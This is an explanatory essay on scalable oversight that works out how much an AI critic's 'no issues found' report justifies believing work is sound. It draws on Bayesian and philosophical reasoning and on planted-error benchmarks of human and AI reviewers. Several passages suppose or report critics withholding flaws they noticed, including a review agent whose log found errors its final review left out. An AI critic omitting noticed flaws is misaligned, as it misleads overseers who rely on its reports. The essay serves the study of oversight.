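# When an AI critic finds no flaw: measuring what critics miss and what their silence justifies believing

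## What a critic's silence is and how much it can show

A critic model is an AI model used to find and describe flaws in a piece of work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof, a scientific paper, or another model's answer to a hard question. The overseer is the person or AI system that then decides whether to accept the work, based partly on the critic's report. Often the report lists problems, which the overseer can check one at a time. Sometimes it contains only the line "no issues found", and is called a null critique, or silence. The term also covers longer reports that don't mention the type of flaw at issue, or any flaw in the part of the work at issue. For example, a critic that lists six misprints in a proof but doesn't mention a false lemma is silent about the lemma.

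Overseers use critics because AI work has become hard to check. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note that even specialists often struggle to verify an AI-written solution. They list critique as one of several proposals for "scalable oversight", methods that would let people judge AI work that is too difficult or too costly to check directly. In debate, two AI agents argue opposite sides before a judge. In a prover-verifier game, a strong but untrusted model must justify its answer in a form that a weaker, trusted model can check. Critique is the simplest of these methods, since one model writes down the flaws it finds and the overseer reads them.

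An overseer can check a reported flaw because the critic gives its location and a description. Silence leaves the overseer with nothing specific to check, so how much it shows depends entirely on how the critic behaves on other works whose flaws someone already knows.

### Four ways to get a silent report

A critic may report no flaw because the work has none. The flaw may also be in a part the critic never examined, such as an appendix that nobody attached. The critic may have read the faulty passage and missed the flaw. Or it may have noticed the flaw and left it out, perhaps because its instructions asked only for serious problems or because its training had rewarded agreeable reports. The overseer sees the same report of no flaw in every case.

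Psychologists have drawn similar distinctions for human sources. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) begins with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which is imagined to orbit the Sun and to be too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody would have evidence of the teapot even if it existed, because no search could reach it, so the lack of evidence is no reason to change one's mind. A source may also be silent because it lacks the expertise to have a view, or because it wants its audience to believe something it thinks is false but is reluctant to lie.

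They tested this last idea on 325 British participants, who read short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. The politician was either the finance minister or a very junior member of parliament. The question came either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. Participants took the silence as a sign that the answer that would have suited the politician was false, and more firmly so when the politician was an expert and lying was illegal. A mathematical model of this reasoning, using the prior beliefs of 49 other people, accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers across eight dialogues.

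The result rests on only eight averages, and the participants were judging a politician, so it is weak evidence of how often a critic model holds something back. In the model behind the result, a source with a strong leaning and no penalty for inaccuracy gives the convenient answer whatever it believes. A critic could end up in that position if its training favoured approval and nobody audited its clean reports. Its "no issues found" would then be about as likely with a flaw as without one.

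A critic reports a flaw with probability c × d × s, where c is the chance that it examines the place where the flaw is, d the chance that it then notices the flaw, and s the chance that it reports what it noticed. With invented values of 90%, 85% and 93%, the product is 71%. A critic that reads only 71% of each work, but catches and reports every flaw in that part, also scores 71%. The difference matters to an overseer worried about one particular passage. If the second critic read that passage, its silence shows that the passage has no flaw; otherwise, its silence is no evidence about the passage. A test that only counts reported flaws cannot distinguish these critics, which is a good reason to record what a critic read.

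### From recall to the chance of a flaw

To measure how often a critic misses flaws, experimenters need works whose flaws they know. They mostly use planted errors, which they insert on purpose. They can also collect natural errors, which arose in ordinary work and someone discovered later. Either kind can be an omission error, which leaves the critic no wrong sentence to point to because the flaw is something missing, such as a condition deleted from a theorem or a disclosure absent from a paper.

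In a hypothetical set of 1,000 works, 300 contain exactly one flaw. The critic finds 71% of the flaws and reports a flaw in 10% of the sound works.

| | Work is flawed | Work is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reports a flaw | 213 | 70 | 283 |
| Critic is silent | 87 | 630 | 717 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate, p, is the share of all works that are flawed, here 30%. Recall, r, is the share of errors that the critic reports, here 213 of 300, or 71%. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound works in which the critic reports a flaw, here 70 of 700, or 10%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 213 of 283, or about 75%.

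Precision is calculated from the row where the critic complained. When the critic reports no flaw, the overseer needs the row below, where 87 of 717 works (about 12%) are flawed.

The same count works for any values. Works that are flawed and draw silence make up p(1 − r) of the total, and works that are sound and draw silence make up (1 − p)(1 − f). So

P(flawed | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

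This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The effect of the critic's silence is easier to see in odds. Before the report, the odds that a work is flawed are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Silence multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), the likelihood ratio of silence, which is the probability of silence if the work is flawed divided by its probability if the work is sound. Young and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for missing evidence in general. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more it lowers them. Here the ratio is 0.29/0.90, or 0.32, which lowers the odds to 0.14 and the probability of a flaw to 12%.

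If recall drops from 71% to 21% and the rest stays the same, the ratio rises to 0.88 and the chance of a flaw after silence is about 27%. The overseer began at 30%, so it has learned almost nothing. The 71% figure comes from a test with a hundred errors planted in psychology papers, and the 21% figure from a test on bugs that software maintainers later fixed.

The base rate matters just as much. With 71% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, silence lowers the chance that a work is flawed from 5% to under 2%, but from 60% only to 33%. So the confidence that silence justifies varies with the base rate, even for one critic with known error rates.

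False alarms also affect how much a critic's silence shows. If recall stays at 71% but the critic complains about 60% of sound works, it is still silent on 87 flawed works, while its silences on sound works drop from 630 to 280. The chance that a work is flawed despite the critic's silence doubles to about 24%. When a critic comments on nearly everything, its silence is weaker evidence that a work is sound, because it is no longer reliably silent on sound works.

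That calculation works only if r and f count the same event. Many experimenters credit a critic only when it names the right error. Recchia and colleagues separately score whether a model correctly judges a solution to be flawed and whether the error it names matches the one a human expert identified. One of their programming datasets consists of arguments with the right verdict on a program but the wrong explanation of its flaw.

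A critic that makes groundless comments on 60% of sound works will probably make them on flawed works too, including some whose real flaw it has missed, so it won't be silent on all the works where it misses the flaw. If groundless comments are equally common on flawed and sound works, and independent of the real finds, the critic is completely silent on 0.29 × 0.40, or 11.6%, of flawed works and on 40% of sound ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.29, and the chance of a flaw after silence is about 11%. On that assumption, the talkative critic's silence is rare, but it isn't weak evidence that a work is sound. The 24% is right if the 71% already includes every complaint about flawed works, or if the overseer is asking about a single passage and has measured both rates for that passage. Interpreting a recall figure from a published test therefore requires knowing what the test counted as a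 hit.

### Several flaws and several critics

The formula assumes that each work has at most one flaw, but real programs and papers can have many. If a work has three flaws and the critic finds each with probability 71%, independently of the others, the probability that it finds none is only 2.4%. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence against several flaws than against a single one. But the probability that the critic reports all three is only 36%, so it misses at least one about two times in three.

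An overseer who has the reported flaws fixed and then treats the work as free of flaws is relying on the critic's silence about the rest of it, possibly without realising it. The flaws already found may even be a reason to expect more, since careless work usually contains more than one mistake.

Recall also varies with the kind of flaw. Suppose half of all flaws are arithmetic slips, which the critic finds 95% of the time, and half are mistaken assumptions, which it finds 47% of the time. Average recall is again 71%, but about nine in ten of the flawed works on which the critic is silent contain a mistaken assumption. Average recall from a test applies only to works with a similar mix of flaws, and whoever plants the errors chooses the mix in the test.

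A second critic can help, depending on what it misses. If two critics each have 71% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, silence from both lowers the probability of a flaw from 30% to about 4%. If the second critic always responds exactly as the first does, the probability stays at 12%, where the first critic's silence left it. Most real pairs fall somewhere between because of correlated misses, the tendency of different critics to overlook the same errors.

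Over-reliance means searching less, or believing more, than the aid's measured reliability warrants. An overseer over-relies on the critic by treating 12% as zero, or by treating 27% as 12% after reading about a better critic.

### What philosophers require of silence

An overseer can learn something from a null critique, although the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", taken literally, implies otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), with the fossil record as the central example. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once lived, and finding a fossil of one would favour common ancestry over separate origins. Failing to find one therefore counts at least slightly against common ancestry, because if an observation is more probable on one hypothesis than on its rival, failing to make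 it is less probable on that hypothesis. In this case the failure is weak evidence. Few organisms fossilise and people have dug in few places, so a failure to find intermediates is nearly as probable if the species are related as if they are not.

By Sober's reasoning, a critic's silence is evidence of soundness whenever its recall exceeds its false-alarm rate. Even silence from the critic with 21% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate is some evidence. If the two rates are equal, silence is no evidence either way, and if the false-alarm rate is higher, silence is slight evidence of a flaw. Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net with a mesh too wide to hold small fish. A catch without small fish is no evidence about whether the lake has any.

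So silence can be evidence, but it may not be enough to justify a belief. Sanford Goldberg, who studies how people depend on one another for knowledge, took up the question of whether it is enough in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). The title expresses the everyday reasoning of someone who rejects a startling rumour because the news would have reported it if it were true.

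Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The Epistemology of Absence-Based Inference*, list five conditions that Goldberg sets for reasoning from a source's silence to be reliable. There must be a source the person relies on. The source must cover the subject reliably. It must have had enough time to discover the fact and report it. It must have been silent. And the person must be receptive, so that any report would have reached them.

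People often assume, without checking, that their sources would have covered something if it were true. In an Illinois Times essay, the writer describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard. But the fall had received relatively little news coverage, so the silence he relied on was no evidence against it.

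An overseer can make the same mistake with a critic told to review only the changed lines of a program. A critic can also run out of time if it hits a computing limit halfway through a long proof. Receptivity fails if a second program condenses the critic's report and drops the item that mattered. Pedersen and Kallestrup endorse Axel Gelfert's related point that when news passes along a chain of agencies, the evidence has to travel beyond the source that first picked it up.

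They also propose a general condition under which, they argue, lacking good enough evidence to believe a claim is itself good enough evidence to disbelieve it. The condition is that, for a high proportion of claims in some domain, the person has evidence for the claim through the source if and only if the claim is true.

If this condition is read simply as a proportion, it is too easy to satisfy where flaws are rare. Suppose 1% of works are flawed and a broken critic never reports anything. For the other 99%, there is no flaw and the overseer has no evidence of one, so the condition holds. Goldberg's demand for reliable coverage excludes this critic, because the critic covers nothing. The source's ability to find flaws therefore has to be a separate requirement from how often its silence is correct.

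Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, builds that requirement into the idea of evidence. *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004) argues that we learn an error is absent only to the extent that we failed to find it with a procedure very likely to detect it if it were present. She calls this property severity. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) splits it into two parts. The data must agree with the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis were false, then with high probability it would not have passed so well.

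If the hypothesis is "this work is sound" and the data are the critic's silence, the probability in Mayo's second part is the critic's recall. A critic with 21% recall has barely tested the work, and one with 71% has tested it moderately. Mayo says in a footnote that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough. Schemes that accept an answer because no rival model could fault it also depend on the rival being likely to find a real fault.

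A test's severity depends on the conclusion being drawn from it. Mayo regards the question "how severe is this test?" as incomplete unless it specifies which hypothesis passed and on what data. When the critic that finds 95% of arithmetic slips and 47% of mistaken assumptions reports no flaw, its silence is good evidence that the arithmetic is right but poor evidence that the assumptions are.

### Probable or well tested

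A Bayesian and a severe tester such as Mayo can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what the overseer should conclude. The Bayesian, who measures belief by probability, concludes that the work has a 12% chance of being flawed. For Mayo, severity measures how well the data have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. The severe tester therefore concludes that the claim of soundness has passed a test that would have caught a flaw 71% of the time.

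False alarms affect the answers differently. If the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 60% and recall stays fixed, the Bayesian's probability of a flaw after silence rises from 12% to 24%, while the chance that the critic would have caught a flaw stays at 71%. False alarms still matter to Mayo because she requires the data to agree with the hypothesis. In one version of this requirement, which Mayo attributes to earlier joint work with Aris Spanos, the data must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Silence still narrowly meets that test, since its probability is 40% if there is no flaw and 29% if there is one.

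The two disagree more when the base rate is extreme. Suppose 1% of works are flawed and we use the critic with 21% recall. After silence, the Bayesian puts the chance of a flaw at 0.9% and may well accept the work. The severe tester objects that the Bayesian was almost as confident before the critic started, and that the critic has hardly probed the work. Now suppose 95% of works are flawed and we use a critic with 95% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. After silence, the Bayesian still thinks the work is slightly more likely flawed than not, at 51%, while the severe tester thinks the claim that the work is sound has passed a demanding test.

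Critics of severity regard this second case as fatal. Spanos (2010) reports that Colin Howson and Peter Achinstein think neglecting base rates completely undermines Mayo's account. The stock example is Isaac, a student from "Fewready Town", where one student in a thousand is ready for college. Isaac's test results are excellent, but with a starting probability of 0.001 he is still very probably not ready. In the blog post *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), Mayo replies that this starting probability is illegitimate, because 0.001 is the chance that a randomly selected student is ready, and it does not follow that Isaac has that probability of being ready.

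Dethier (2025) reviews the exchange in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* and finds no winner. Howson's version rests on a misunderstanding of classical statistics. Achinstein's improved version depends on largely undefended assumptions about what people care about when they evaluate a hypothesis. Mayo's positive arguments are unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already sympathise with the classical view.

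An overseer who accepts or rejects thousands of similar programs mostly cares how many flawed ones get through, and for that purpose the 12% is the number to use. Thorough checks on a random sample would supply the base rate, and Mayo herself describes a statistical tradition that permits probabilities for hypotheses when those probabilities rest on objective frequencies. But a single proof of a new theorem belongs to no obvious stream of similar cases, so the 30% would be a guess, and the critic's recall on comparable proofs may be the only quantity anyone has measured. Reporting that recall is then more honest than reporting a probability that mostly reflects the guess.

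Mayo also objects to tests that compare only two hypotheses when there are more, and takes an example from three opponents, Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it overwhelmingly supports "90% of swans are white" over that rival, but it hardly tests the 90% figure. Similarly, if a critic never misses an arithmetic slip, its silence rules out an arithmetic slip but not a mistaken assumption. The formula for P(flawed | silence) avoids this problem only if r is an average over all the ways works of that sort go wrong.

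The two sides also differ in how they treat the way a report came about. Suppose an author runs the critic up to five times on a work, stops at the first silent report and hands over only that one. If the runs are independent and recall is 71%, a flawed work yields at least one silent report 82% of the time, so the procedure exposes the flaw in only 18% of cases. Mayo would count this as a biasing selection effect, a way of choosing data that undermines the severity of the test. A Bayesian who knows what the author did reaches a similar verdict, because the evidence is now that the critic was silent at least once in up to five runs. The chance of a flaw given that evidence is 26%, instead of the 12% given silence on a single run.

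If the author hands over every report, the Bayesian also has no trouble, because four complaints followed by one silence are about 800 times as probable for a flawed work as for a sound one. Mayo holds that the plan to stop at the first silence still matters when all the reports are available. Those who accept the likelihood principle disagree, because they hold that all the evidence lies in how probable each hypothesis makes the data actually observed. On either view, an overseer with one clean report needs to find out how many times the author ran the critic.

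## Reviewers given papers with planted errors

Long before anyone asked an AI model for a critique, journal editors had to judge how likely it was that a reviewer who raised no serious objection had missed a serious flaw. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, measured how often its reviewers missed flaws by sending them papers with planted errors. Researchers now test AI reviewers in much the same way.

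### The BMJ trial

The trial's organisers took three published papers, each about a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. One of the major errors was biased randomisation, a method of assigning participants that makes the groups differ from the start.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports results for 607 reviewers. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Recall was therefore 29% to 33%, and a typical reviewer missed about six of the nine errors in each paper.

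The trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), mainly tested whether training would help. After the first paper, one group attended a day of teaching, a second received a self-study package, and a control group received nothing. On the second paper, two or three months later, the self-study group found 3.14 major errors, the taught group 2.96 and the control group 2.13. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more of the nine major errors than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper the gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for scores on the first paper. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

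Training had a clearer effect on verdicts. In the self-study group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper, against 76% of the control group, even though the control group found only 24% of the major errors. When a paper has nine major errors, a reviewer needs to find only one or two to know that something is badly wrong. Few real submissions are that bad, so the 24% detection rate is the better guide for an editor worried about a single flaw.

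Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection had identified the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of the others for each paper. Some difference was to be expected, since finding a fatal flaw is a reason to reject. The difference still matters because an editor about to publish is usually relying on the reviewers' lack of objections.

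Suppose that reviewers never report biased randomisation where there is none, and that the editor starts with a 30% chance that it is present. If a reviewer doesn't mention it, that chance falls below 15% when the reviewer recommends rejection but stays above 20% when the reviewer doesn't. Both figures ignore any evidence the recommendation itself gives about the flaw. An editor who applies the average recall to a favourable report will be too confident that the randomisation was unbiased.

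Reviewers also differed more than chance would explain. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors, independently of the others, their totals would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, reports 1.9 for the first paper. With that much spread, more reviewers will find nothing than the average suggests. HowStuffWorks, in a popular summary of an earlier BMJ test with eight planted errors, reports that 221 reviewers found a median of two and that 16% found none. If each reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding each error, only 10% would have found none.

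These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed. In *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015), a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who appears to have taken part in the same earlier test recalls calling the paper unpublishable, listing three of its fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. The reviewer had no reason to list more, but every other error was counted as a miss. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers in the later trial had also stopped once they had enough to condemn the paper.

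Other features of the trial could have raised or lowered the number of errors found. The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them more or less thorough. A few looked up the original articles and either assumed that the work must be good or realised that someone had altered it and searched harder. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who stayed, so the later averages come from a group that was better at finding errors.

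### Planting errors automatically

Writing errors by hand is slow, and the BMJ trial had only three papers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to plant the errors. They began with 623 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, because papers that have passed peer review are less likely to contain serious errors already. They took only papers first posted after January 2025, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the correct version in training. They also needed the source files so that a model could edit the text cleanly.

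A model then listed each paper's main falsifiable claims and, for each one, rewrote one or more passages to introduce an error that undermined it. The instructions called for a conceptual flaw that fitted the surrounding text and a reader could detect from the paper alone. Xi and colleagues ran this procedure once with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and once with OpenAI's GPT 5, then filtered the results.

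| Errors remaining after each step | Planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Drop those that announce themselves or restate a known limitation | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Drop those the model judges too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Drop those whose original passage isn't in the paper | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Drop those the planting model can find | 1,560 | 632 |
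| Drop those whose paper no longer compiles | 1,287 | 468 |
| Keep one per paper | 448 | 265 |

The fifth step probably makes recall on this set lower than it would be on the errors as first written. A fresh copy of the planting model was told that the altered paper contained a broken claim and tried to locate it. GPT 5 found 53% of its own errors and Gemini found 47%. Xi and colleagues discarded all of these, so every remaining error is one that the planting model missed at least once.

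The last row adds up to 713 paper-error pairs. There were only 623 host papers, so at least 90 appear twice, with a different error each time.

Each critic received an altered paper as a PDF and returned up to ten excerpts that might contain errors, the most important first. Excerpts had a length limit so that a critic couldn't score by quoting large parts of the paper. The answer key contained the rewritten passages and any other passages that the change had made wrong. For instance, changing the description of an algorithm may make a statement elsewhere about its running time false.

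The scoring program compared each excerpt with the key by counting the word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. It divided this count by the length of the longer passage and subtracted the result from 1. An excerpt counted as a hit if it scored above 0.5 or if a language model judged that it matched the error.

GPT 5 did best of the five models. Its first excerpt contained the planted error in 9.0% of cases, its first three in 19.2% and its first ten in 39.1%, so even with ten guesses it missed the error in about six papers out of ten. An earlier candidate, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had frequently detected no errors, and Xi and colleagues replaced it with a newer version before the main test.

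### Review systems and the kinds of error they miss

Those critics were single models answering a single prompt, but by 2026 authors could also use review systems that call a model many times. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these systems with a single-prompt baseline. OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, checks a paper one passage at a time against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of earlier definitions and claims. Coarse, also open source, gives sections to separate agents, then merges and filters their comments. Reviewer3 is a commercial product whose model and prompts aren't public.

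The test papers came from eight subjects, including econometrics and genomics, and a model tried to plant about 20 errors in each. Surface errors are small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. Claim errors are false statements, such as a theorem missing a necessary condition. Reasoning errors break an argument, for example by making it circular, and experimental errors include reversing cause and effect and misreading results. A critic scored a hit only if it quoted the altered text and explained the planted error. The figures below are for the 24 papers on which Nguyen and colleagues ran the most expensive models.

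| Recall | All | Experimental | Claim | Reasoning | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| Single prompt to GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 35.4% | 28.1% | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| Coarse with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.7% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 40.0% | 16.0% |

The best configuration found more than four fifths of the experimental and claim errors but under half of the surface errors. Its silence about an equation is therefore much weaker evidence that the equation is correct than its overall recall suggests. The running summary helped with errors in prose, which may conflict with something many pages away, but made almost no difference to errors visible within one equation. The figures in the reasoning column are the least certain. Reviewer3's 10% has a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 33%.

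Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Reviewer3 and coarse score badly because their makers designed them to give authors five to ten priority comments rather than a full list of flaws. If a paper contains 20 planted errors and each comment covers one of them, a tool that makes ten comments can't exceed 50% recall. Such a tool may still be useful to an author, but the lack of a comment on a passage is only weak evidence that the passage is sound.

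For coarse, the explanation is only partly convincing. In a separate experiment on conference papers, coarse with the same DeepSeek model averaged about 19 comments on each of the less well-regarded papers. If it made as many comments on the altered papers, brevity can hardly account for its recall of 21%.

In that separate experiment, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged about 16 comments per paper on papers with high citations, awards or review scores, and 22 on papers that ranked low on these measures. An overseer using this system will hardly ever receive a report with no comments, so they will usually have to interpret silence about one passage or one type of flaw.

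### Errors that the reviewer noticed and left out

A log of the critic's reading can show whether it missed an error or noticed it but didn't report it. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents a review agent that keeps such a log. As it reads, the agent records claims to check, open questions and notes, and it revises these entries when it reaches later sections that are relevant to them. The final review must cite log entries for every strength and weakness it lists.

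The agent reviewed 115 papers that Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych had altered for an earlier study. Each paper contained one planted logical error affecting a finding, a result or a conclusion. The agent's reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, against 21% for the best rival, which ran on a much larger model. Two other systems, trained to imitate reviews and built on a model the same size as the agent's, mentioned 2% and 5%. The agent's six-point lead amounts to about seven papers, and its 27% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so the best rival could easily come out ahead in a second test.

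Fang and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. In some of the failures they examined, the agent had identified the error in its log but left it out of the review. The agent's chance of noticing an error was therefore higher than 27%, and an overseer who read the log as well as the review would have caught more errors. In other cases the agent had overlooked inconsistent numbers or confused cause and effect.

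The agent's training may help explain the omissions. The agent was rewarded for valid actions, for a complete review with at least one strength and one weakness, for technical depth, for criticism tied to the paper's content, and for an overall score close to the human reviewers' average. No part of the reward depended on finding the most serious flaw. A detailed, well-supported complaint about a minor flaw could score well, and requiring at least one weakness discouraged the agent from reporting no weaknesses, even in a perfect paper. The training also penalised the agent for finishing before it had read every main section, so it is less likely to have missed errors by skipping pages.

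Two people checked 120 points from the agent's reviews and found that, for 84.2% of the points, the log supported the point and the paper supported the log. This result is reassuring about what the agent reported, but it doesn't measure how many errors the agent missed.

### Choices that change the measured recall

The critics' ability explains only part of the range in the results above, from 2% to 71.6%. Another reason is that some experimenters ask for a full review and others for a search for errors. Xi and colleagues asked for errors because earlier work by Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah, on 13 papers with one planted error each, had found that GPT-4 did poorly when asked to review a paper and better when asked to look for errors. A reviewer also has to cover novelty, clarity and significance, and may leave out a flaw that someone looking only for errors would list. ProReviewer's 27% comes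 from full reviews and GPT 5's 39.1% from a search for errors, so comparing the two figures doesn't reliably show which is the better critic. When a general review reports no flaw, an overseer shouldn't use the recall from an error search to judge how likely it is that the paper has none.

A cap on the number of comments affects some critics much more than others. GPT 5 typically returned nine excerpts and Gemini 2.5 Pro four. With three guesses each, GPT 5's recall was 19.2% and Gemini's was 15.7%. With ten, GPT 5's was 39.1% and Gemini's was 19.8%. Gemini's recall had levelled off by the fourth guess, so a higher cap would not have helped it. GPT 5's was still rising at the tenth, so some of its misses may be errors that it would have listed eleventh.

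Recall also depends on which model plants the errors. GPT 5 found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini planted and 30.9% of its own, and the other four critics also did worse on GPT 5's errors. GPT 5 may write subtler errors, or it may have been stricter in discarding easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues worry that models may plant mistakes that other models readily notice. Recall on planted errors would then overstate recall on the errors that human experts care about. Finding out whether planted errors resemble natural ones requires a test on natural errors.

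Some planted errors are also not clearly errors. Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of theirs and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors at all. A good critic should not flag an invalid error, but the scoring counts that as a miss. If the full set had the same share of invalid errors (17.5%, counting the ambiguous ones), the best system's recall on valid errors would be between about 66%, if it had flagged all the invalid ones, and about 87%, if it had flagged none. Numerical edits were among the most likely to be invalid, so the low recall on surface errors may partly reflect invalid errors in the test set.

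The results also depend on how comments are matched to planted errors. Xi and colleagues checked their automatic scoring against 253 cases on which two human annotators agreed. It recognised 62 of the 63 hits and wrongly credited six of the 190 misses. Correcting for both kinds of mistake would lower GPT 5's score only from 39.1% to about 38%. A looser definition of a hit could make a much bigger difference. FLAWS counts a hit when a critic quotes the right passage, even if it has misunderstood the problem. Nguyen and colleagues also required the right explanation.

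Flaws already in the host paper complicate scoring in two ways. If a paper has four flaws that nobody knew about, a critic limited to three comments may use all three on those and score zero. And when a critic objects to an unaltered passage, the experimenters need an expert to tell whether it has found an existing error or invented one. For this reason Nguyen and colleagues measured recall but not precision. They do have some evidence about precision from a public version of OpenAIReview, whose users voted down 283 comments. A model sorted these by likely reason and classed 109 as false positives.

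Nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of silence without a false-alarm rate. An easy way to measure that rate is to also run the critic on the original papers and count how often it objects to the passages that the experimenters later alter. Suppose GPT 5 objected to 5% of those original passages (an invented figure). With its 39.1% recall on the altered ones, silence about a passage would reduce a 30% chance of a flaw to about 22%. With 71.6% recall and the same false-alarm rate, the chance would drop to about 11%.

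### How many planted errors a test needs

A critic that finds every planted error may still miss errors in future. If its true miss rate is m, it finds all of n independent errors with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of m that would make this result less likely than 5%. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) ≈ −3.0. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so the largest miss rate the result allows is about 3/n.

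A critic that catches all 30 errors in a test could still be missing 10% of errors, and one that catches all 300 could be missing 1%. With a 30% base rate of flaws and a 10% false-alarm rate, the critic's silence leaves at most about a 4.5% chance of a flaw after the first test and about 0.5% after the second. Showing that a critic misses no more than 5% of errors takes 60 errors if it finds them all, about 95 if it misses one and about 126 if it misses two. Each kind of error the overseer wants to rely on the critic to catch needs this many, so a test covering four kinds needs at least 240 errors.

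When a critic misses a substantial share of n planted errors, its recall r has the usual 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). GPT 5 found 39.1% of 713 errors, which gives a margin of about 3.6 percentage points. Measuring a recall near 70% to within five points takes about 320 errors.

All of this assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful when many errors share a paper. A critic that can't follow a paper's notation may miss every error in it. The standard correction divides the number of errors by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of errors per paper and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a paper are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Consider a test with 480 errors, 20 in each of 24 papers. If ρ is 0.1, they count as about 166 independent errors, and a critic that catches them all could still have a miss rate as high as 1.8%, compared with 0.6% if all 480 were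 independent. If ρ is 1, they count as only 24, and the critic could be missing one error in eight.

Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole papers, which keeps each paper's errors together. They drew papers at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculated recall, and did this many times. The best configuration's recall was 71.6%, with an interval from 65.6% to 76.9%, about as wide as 245 independent errors would give. The method fails for a critic with a perfect score, because no resample can contain a miss, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. In that case the 3/n rule, with n reduced for clustering, is safer.

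Adding reviewers doesn't make up for having few papers. At least 418 people reviewed each paper in the BMJ trial, enough to estimate the average for the first paper to within about 0.2 of an error. But there were only 27 major errors, in three papers on similar subjects, and biased randomisation was in all three. The trial therefore measures how BMJ reviewers handled those papers much more precisely than it predicts what they would miss in others. For a fixed number of planted errors, putting one in each paper gives the most information about papers the critic hasn't seen.

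## One hundred errors planted in psychology papers: pooled critics and missing text

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, gave the same ten altered psychology papers to eleven review systems. The results therefore show how often different systems miss the same errors, and so how much confidence is justified when several of them find nothing.

Litvak listed 62 kinds of error, drawn partly from existing checklists, and planted ten errors in each paper. General-purpose models solved the first version immediately, so Litvak made harder errors, often by deleting text. In one paper, Litvak deleted a statistical transformation that any meta-analysis (a study combining the results of earlier studies) requires. In another, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. Both are omission errors, though a careful reader could still notice that something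 was missing.

A language model compared each system's comments with the planted errors and credited only precise matches. Litvak spot-checked the matches but did not check all 100 errors by hand, so a few of the errors may be invalid.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Errors caught per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 | 14 |
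| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 19 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 56 | 278 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 18 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 | 24 |

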